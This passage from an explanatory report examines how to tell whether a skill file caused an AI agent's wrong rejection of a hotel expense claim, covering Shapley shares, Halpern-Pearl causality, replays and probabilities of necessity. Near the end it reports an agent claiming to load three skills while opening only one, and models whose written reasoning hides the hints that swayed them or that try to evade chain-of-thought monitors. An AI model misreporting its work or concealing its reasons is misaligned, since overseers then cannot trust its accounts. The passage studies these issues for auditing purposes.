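The test could measure one skill's contribution only to within about 4 points. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the margin for the interaction is close to 6 points, so the effect is barely distinguishable from chance. On another benchmark, HotpotQA, the estimated contribution of `insert` was −3.5 points, with an interval that included zero, so the benefit may not carry over to other tasks. Zhao and colleagues considered that a full Shapley calculation took too much computation to repeat every time the agent proposes a new skill. Their selection method removes random groups of skills and averages the effect, without giving each skill its own share.

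### What a share of the credit means

A skill can have several correct Shapley shares, depending on which components are counted and what else is in the context. Suppose that, in the case where either A or B is enough, B is the staff handbook instead of a skill. If the handbook is always in the context, adding A changes nothing, so A gets no credit. If the company counts the handbook as a component, A gets 0.15. If it runs the test without the handbook, A gets 0.3.

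Splitting or copying a skill also changes the shares. If three skills each contain the limit and any one is enough, each gets 0.1. An author who published two of the three would get 0.2 in total, compared with 0.15 if they had published only one. A marketplace that paid authors by Shapley share would therefore reward them for uploading copies.

A share doesn't show what or who is to blame for a particular mistake either. Expense-policy could have a share of 15 points because it helps the agent with most claims, and its outdated 60-day limit could still have caused the wrong rejection of the 70-day-old hotel receipt. Fraud-check might have a negative share because it makes the agent too strict with taxi receipts, but that wouldn't show that it affected the hotel claim. Neither figure shows who wrote the outdated limit or who should have reviewed the rejections.

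The Shapley formula can also divide credit within a single run, but this requires different data. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies it to the actions of a reinforcement-learning agent in one recorded run. The method replaces some of the actions with those of a baseline policy, a rule for what the agent would otherwise do, and simulates the result. Where the simulated run matches the recorded one, the method keeps the recorded chance events, which helps to separate the agent's choices from luck. If a coin flip decided the reward regardless of the agent's last action, that action gets no credit. The shares depend on the baseline policy, and they go to actions, not to the texts the agent read before acting.

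## Can a skill's role in one past decision be reconstructed?

A skill's role in a past decision can be reconstructed only in part. A company that saved enough of the run can repeat the decision with and without the skill's text and calculate a range for the probability that the agent would have decided differently without the skill. Sometimes that range is narrow enough to settle the question. But if another text contained the same rule, even a perfect replay may not show which one the agent relied on.

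### What a skill tends to cause and what it caused

Running an agent many times with and without the expense-policy skill can test whether the skill makes it reject more claims. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this kind of general relationship type causality. Actual causality concerns a single event, such as whether the skill caused the rejection of a particular hotel claim. Neither kind implies the other. Similarly, a skill's share of the credit doesn't show what caused a particular mistake.

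Lawyers often judge what caused a single event by asking whether the event would have happened "but for" the supposed cause. In the hotel case, both the expense-policy skill and the staff handbook contain the 60-day limit, and both were in the agent's context. If either had been missing, the agent would probably still have rejected the 70-day-old receipt because of the other. By this test, neither text caused the rejection, although the agent might well have approved the claim if neither had contained the limit. This is called overdetermination, where two or more factors are each enough to produce the outcome.

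The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one factor produces the outcome but a backup would have produced it otherwise. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, but we still want to call Suzy's throw the cause. Suppose the handbook is moved out of the context and into a file that the agent opens only if it finds no suitable skill. If the agent opens expense-policy and rejects the claim, the skill caused the rejection, even though the agent would otherwise have opened the handbook and rejected the claim anyway.

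### Halpern and Pearl's account

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with these cases by writing down what depends on what. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a situation with variables and an equation for each variable that other parts of the situation determine. Under Halpern's 2015 version of their definition, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

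1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. If we hold some set of other variables at the values they actually had (the set may be empty), changing the factor would prevent the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the factor meets the first two conditions.

In the preemption case, let S mean that the skill with the 60-day limit is available, H that the handbook contains the limit, C that the agent consults the handbook, and R that it rejects the claim. The agent consults the handbook only without the skill:

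C = not S

R = S or (C and H)

In the actual run, S, H and R were true and C was false because the agent never opened the handbook. If we hold C false and remove the skill, the agent doesn't reject the claim, so the skill is a cause. The handbook is not a cause, because the agent still rejects the claim without it, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. A log of the files the agent opened could support this conclusion.

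When both texts are in the context from the start, the equation is R = S or H. Removing either text leaves the other to produce the rejection, so neither is a cause by itself. Removing both prevents the rejection, so the pair is the cause and each text is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions of the definition allow us to suppose that the handbook had no limit, which makes the skill a cause by itself. Under either definition, the handbook's maintainer and the skill's maintainer share responsibility.

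The answer also depends on which variables the company includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how a fire started can turn a part of a cause into a full cause. For the hotel claim, such a variable might represent whether the model took the limit from the skill or the handbook while writing its answer, but an ordinary log doesn't contain that information. Philosophers also disagree about the definition. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that both main theories in this tradition violate a basic constraint on how to treat such cases. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

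These equations are also hard to apply to AI agents because they give one result once all the background conditions are fixed, while a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. The random draws would have to count as background conditions, and the company rarely knows what they were. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites a 2025 extension of this approach to models in which the same conditions can lead to different outcomes. In practice, a company can repeat the decision many times and see how often the outcome changes.

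### Replaying the hotel decision

At 09:14:05 the agent asked for expense-policy, and a second later the harness returned its text. A replay should start between these two events.

1. **Restore the state.** The company loads the saved conversation, files and tool data, as described earlier, into an isolated copy of the system. The claims tool must not touch real claims, or the replay could send the employee another rejection.
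2. **Check the restored state.** The company continues the run with nothing changed and compares the result with the original run.
3. **Choose what to return instead of the skill.** Neutral text of the same length tests whether the skill's contents mattered. The same skill with a 90-day limit tests whether the outdated limit mattered. An error message is a poor choice, because the agent may go looking for the skill elsewhere.
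4. **Run both versions many times.** The company might run 100 replays with the real text and 100 with the substitute, in random order, and let each continue to a decision.
5. **Compare the outcomes.** The company should define the outcome in advance, for example as a rejection because of the receipt's age. Otherwise it may count a rejection for a missing signature as the same result.

The company is investigating this claim because the agent rejected it, so the original rejection shouldn't count as one of the 100 runs with the skill. Like the local invocation effect, the comparison leaves out any influence of the skill's description.

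A restored state can pass a hash check and still behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies had the same hash as the originals, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The snapshots didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original.

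For each of the 24 states, the five copies agreed with one another, even when they all differed from the original. A company that only compared its replays with each other would therefore have missed the error. The final score was the same in every case, so the experiment doesn't show that such errors change decisions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend reporting how often restored runs match live ones, and found that this isn't reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

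A replay also needs a control that restarts the run without changing anything else. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether replacing one action would have rescued a failed run. It restores the state before that action, lets the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with the original action, and compares the results. Without the control runs, a lucky second attempt would look like a successful repair.

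Without such a control, a step unconnected to the result can appear to affect it, as Mahale (2026) shows in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. He compared the average result of replays directly with the original outcome in an artificial four-step process. Because everything after each step was decided afresh in the replays, the unconnected step appeared to have an effect of −0.50, the same as the step that mattered most. Comparing replays with control replays would give the unconnected step an effect of zero.

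### How likely is it that the skill was necessary?

Suppose the agent rejects the claim in 90% of the replays with the skill and in 80% of those without it. The 10-point difference is an average effect. The employee wants to know something else: given that the agent had the skill and rejected the claim, what is the probability that it wouldn't have rejected it without the skill? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity (PN) and give limits for it:

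max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rejection rate with the skill and p₀ is the rate without it.

The limits come from counting. Imagine 100 occasions on which we could see the agent's decision both with and without the skill. It approves the claim on 10 occasions with the skill and on 20 without it. It can approve the claim both ways on at most 10 occasions, so there are between 10 and 20 occasions on which it rejects the claim with the skill but would approve it without. That is between 11% and 22% of the 90 rejections with the skill.

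| Rejected with the skill | Rejected without it | Probability that the skill was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 11% to 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 89% to 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 33% to 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% to 11% |

With rates of 90% and 10%, the company can tell the employee that the skill was very probably necessary for the rejection. With 60% and 40%, the skill could have been necessary in anywhere from a third of such rejections to all of them. More replays won't narrow that range, because no single run shows what the agent would have done both with and without the skill. Tian and Pearl prove that their limits can't be narrowed without further assumptions.

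One such assumption is that the skill never turns a rejection into an approval. PN then equals the lower limit, which is 11% in the first row. The assumption would be reasonable for a skill that contained only the 60-day limit, but not for one that also lists exceptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of what causes what can also narrow the limits.

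The limits themselves rest on several assumptions:

- **Nothing else differs systematically between the two versions.** If the replays with the skill ran on Monday and the others on Friday, after a change to the model, the comparison would mix the two effects.
- **The original run was like the replays with the skill.** If the restored state lacks something that influenced the agent, the rates describe a different decision.
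- **The rates are accurate.** With 100 replays of each version, the lower limit of 11% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 3 points. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) deals with how much data such estimates need.

According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often accepted that an exposure caused a harm if it more than doubled the risk. Doubling the risk means that PN is at least 50%. In the second row, the skill multiplied the probability of rejection by nine, which is well above that threshold. But a smaller increase doesn't rule out a high PN. In the third row, the skill raised the probability by only half, yet PN could be as high as 100%.

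A low PN doesn't clear the skill either, because overdetermination also produces one. The company can check for this by changing the handbook as well (the results are invented):

| Texts that contain the 60-day limit | Rejections in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Skill and handbook | 90 |
| Skill only | 90 |
| Handbook only | 90 |
| Neither | 10 |

Removing the skill alone doesn't change the number of rejections, so its PN is between 0% and 11%. Removing the limit from both the skill and the handbook lowers rejections from 90 to 10, so the probability that the rejection required the limit to be in at least one of them is between 89% and 100%. This fits Halpern's conclusion that the pair is the cause. The employee's letter could then truthfully give the 60-day limit as the reason, without attributing it to the skill or the handbook.

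### When the model, the tools or the data have changed

If the provider has updated the model, the replays show how the new model would decide the claim. The new model might give the skill more weight than the old one did, or make fewer mistakes with dates. Replaying the decision with nothing changed can reveal a large difference between the models, for example if the new model approves the claim almost every time. It can't prove the models are alike, because the company has only one original decision to compare with. If the old model is no longer available, there may be no way to estimate the skill's role in the decision.

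A company that rents a model over the internet may get different answers to the same prompt, even if the model hasn't changed. Mahale cites a test in which researchers sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers differed because the server's calculations changed slightly with the number of other requests it was processing. Software that prevents this made all 1,000 answers identical, but the model's provider has to install it. The company can still compare rejection rates over many replays, provided these differences affect both versions equally.

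Changed data can be more misleading. By the time of the replay, the claims database will contain the original rejection. If the agent looks up the hotel claim and finds that rejection, it may well reject the claim again, with or without the skill. Returning the saved tool results avoids this as long as the agent makes the same calls. But without the skill, the agent may make a new call, such as looking up the company's travel rules, that has no saved result. The company then has to restore the old database and documents, or exclude those runs and report how many there were. Excluding them can bias the comparison, because they are the runs in which removing the skill is most likely to have made a difference.

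### Keeping the randomness fixed

Ordinary replays give the agent new random draws each time. In principle, we could instead keep the original draws and ask what the agent would have written without the skill. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that this differs from asking what happens on average after a change.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate program called a sampler picks one. In the Gumbel-max method, the sampler adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Anyone who saved the random numbers can remove the skill from the context, have the model recalculate the probabilities, and add the same numbers to the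 new logarithms.

Suppose the decision comes down to one token. The probability of "reject" is 90% with the skill and 80% without it. The random numbers in this example are invented:

| Token | Log-probability with the skill | Random number | Total with the skill | Log-probability without it | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.22 | 0.08 |
| Approve | −2.30 | 2.20 | −0.10 | −1.61 | 0.59 |

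"Reject" has the higher total with the skill, but "approve" has the higher total when the same random numbers are used without it. On this account, the skill was necessary for this rejection, even though the agent would have rejected the claim 80% of the time without it.

If nobody saved the random numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues' method can generate sets of them that are consistent with the text the model wrote. Many different sets will fit, so the answer becomes a probability again. In a choice between two tokens, that probability is always the low end of Tian and Pearl's range, which is 11% here. This is because the sampler has a property that *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability. With the same random numbers, it keeps its original choice if the relative odds of that choice have gone up. The method assumes this property, which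 removes the uncertainty behind the range of 11% to 22%. A different sampler could produce the same probabilities but different answers about what would have happened.

Over a whole run, the results also become harder to interpret. If the agent writes one extra word without the skill, all the later random numbers apply to different choices. Even before the texts diverge, how often the two runs pick the same token depends on how the sampler uses the random numbers. Mahale calculated how often two slightly different sets of token probabilities lead to the same token, using simulations with artificial probabilities rather than tests on a language model. When the two sets differ by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best possible method picks the same token 82% of the time. Reusing one random number per token did so between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on the size of the vocabulary and the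 spread of the probabilities.

Keeping the randomness fixed can also hide a skill's influence. In Mahale's artificial process, the decisive step had a total effect of exactly zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out. Similarly, expense-policy might make the agent more lenient about an untidy receipt but also lead it to calculate the receipt's age. If the two effects cancel out, removing the skill doesn't change the decision, even though the agent used it.

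Most users of closed models can't apply these methods, which require the model's probabilities for all possible tokens, control over the sampler, and a way to rerun both the model and the sampler with a different context. A provider typically returns the text and, at most, probabilities for a few likely tokens. Mahale proposes that providers of high-risk systems should have to record the random draws. Until providers do, fixed-randomness analysis is realistic mainly for companies that run an open-weight model on their own servers.

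### Removing passages from the context

A replay that removes the whole skill doesn't show which of its sentences mattered. Context attribution estimates this by removing passages and measuring how the answer changes. The best-known early method is ContextCite, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2024. It divides the context into parts such as sentences, removes random selections of them, and measures how probable the model's original answer is each time. It then fits a simple formula that gives each part a weight, and a high weight means that the part made the answer more likely.

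In the hotel case, the company could apply ContextCite to the handbook, the skill and the claim. Its random selections sometimes remove the 60-day limit from both the handbook and the skill, so it can detect an overlap that removing one sentence at a time would miss. But its formula adds up separate weights, so it can't express that either copy of the limit is enough for a rejection. The method also needs the probability of the original answer. With a closed model, the company may have to estimate this by generating many answers and counting the rejections.

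ContextCite explains one response, but an agent takes many steps. By the time the agent rejected the hotel claim, it had run the date script that expense-policy prescribes, and the result was in its context. Deleting the skill just before the final request would leave that result in place and understate the skill's influence. The company should remove the passage where it first appears and rerun every step after it.

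*Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies search agents by deleting each of the ten documents shown at every search step in turn, and replaying the run from that point each time. It reports that how useful a document is by itself doesn't predict how much it helps the agent over several steps. The paper attributes every later difference to the deleted document, which is justified only if the run would otherwise have repeated exactly. If it wouldn't, each deletion needs several replays and a control with nothing deleted.

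A passage's effect can also depend on where it appears. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a 2026 experiment that presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or its memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points less often when they appeared as the model's own thoughts. Moving the 60-day limit from the skill to the handbook could therefore change how the agent treats it, even if the wording stays the same.

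### How well can automated readers find the decisive step?

Because replays take a lot of compute, many researchers instead have a language model read the trace of a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. They usually look for the decisive error, which *FALAT* (2026) defines as one whose correction would have fixed the final result. Researchers generally report step accuracy, the share of failures for which a method names the right step. In systems with several agents, they also report agent accuracy, the share for which it names the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

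*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, the best early method found the step that caused the failure only about 14% of the time. Reported scores are higher for newer methods, including FALAT. *DeFA* (2026) first maps how errors spread through a run. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another uses it to compare rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. DeFA identifies step 16 as the cause, which matches the benchmark's label. It chooses this step by having a language model judge whether a correction there would have rescued the run, without testing the correction.

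Existing methods are less reliable on long traces, according to both *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) and *DCFA* (2026). The answer keys are also doubtful, because people can reasonably disagree about which step was decisive. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis in which always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of failures on existing test suites. The same rule did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step.

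Canale and Soulis therefore score a diagnosis by whether acting on it fixes the run. Their test uses 62 failed runs by small models in a simulated online shop, with an average of 66 steps each. A larger model, told that the run failed, reads all of it and proposes one replacement action at one step. The original agent then continues from there. Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models tested, with corrections that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control runs. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. In 5 of the 62 runs, no model's correction worked. Forcing a strong model to act at the last step, a shortcut that works on older benchmarks, lowered its score here by 17.1 points.

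Current models can repair many failures after reading a trace, but a successful repair doesn't identify the cause. If the agent had miscounted the receipt's age, telling it to look up the correct limit might still lead to the right decision because the agent would check its work again. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a correction can work without being made at the earliest cause of the failure. They also selected failures from which the agents rarely recovered by themselves, while in ordinary work an agent may well succeed on a second try without help.

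Chance can mislead other replay methods too. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for each step and marks the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. If an agent had a 20% chance of succeeding on any new attempt, five attempts would mark a harmless step as responsible 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), an error that control runs would reveal.

Methods can also pick different steps because they use different criteria. Causal Agent Replay picks the latest step that still had a clear effect, which is roughly the point where the outcome became fixed. Mahale picks the step that contributed most to the difference. In his artificial process, the two rules picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs. For the hotel claim, one rule might pick the call that entered the rejection, and the other might pick the opening of expense-policy. Neither result would show whether the agent relied on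 the skill or the handbook.

As with logged skills, an error that is common in failed runs may not have caused the failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which inadequate checking of results was also common in successful runs.

### Can the agent explain its own decision?

An agent's statement that it loaded a skill is easy to check and shouldn't serve as evidence by itself. The agent in the cruise-control example announced three skills but opened only one. *How do you know Claude Code actually loaded your skill?* (rulestack, 2026) describes a project in which the agent should load three skills on every full run. Since 24 September 2026, its developers have checked the transcript instead of trusting the agent's claim to have read them. Anthropic's *debug your config* says that Claude Code's `/context` command lists what occupies the context window, including skills. But a skill's description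 can be in the context window without its instructions, and the command covers only the current session, so it can't show what was there when the agent rejected a claim last month.

The agent's reasons are much harder to check. If the employee asks why it rejected the claim, the agent writes a new explanation based on whatever is in its context at that point. In a new session, that may be only the log, and the agent's answer is then no better than that of any other model reading the same log. Reasoning written before the decision is better evidence because it could have influenced the decision, but it can still leave out factors that affected the decision.

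In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A skill's text could similarly influence an agent without appearing in its reasoning, so a written explanation that doesn't mention the skill wouldn't rule out its influence.

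Written reasoning can still be useful. Models can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but a difficult task may force them to work through the steps in writing. Google DeepMind's *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) found that models had trouble hiding their intentions on such tasks. If expense-policy requires a long calculation, the reasoning will probably show whether the agent carried it out. It is less likely to show which of two identical sentences made the agent apply a 60-day limit. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so their figures may not apply to current ones.

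If models overlook errors in their own thoughts that they would correct in someone else's text, as the 2026 experiment with relabelled claims suggests, an agent asked to review its own decision may also be too quick to defend it. The company could give the trace to a separate model as a document to examine, although that model would still be guessing about causes.

An agent's explanation is most useful as something to test. Suppose the agent says it took the limit from the handbook. The company could replay the decision with a limit of 65 days in the handbook and 60 in the skill. A 70-day-old receipt is too old under both, so the agent should still reject the claim, but the number in its stated reason would suggest which text it used. The company should also run the test with the two numbers swapped, in case the agent cites whichever limit is stricter. If the agent cites the skill's number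 in nearly all the replays, its explanation is probably wrong. The test isn't conclusive, because the agent may notice that the limits differ and start comparing the documents, which it had no reason to do in the original run.
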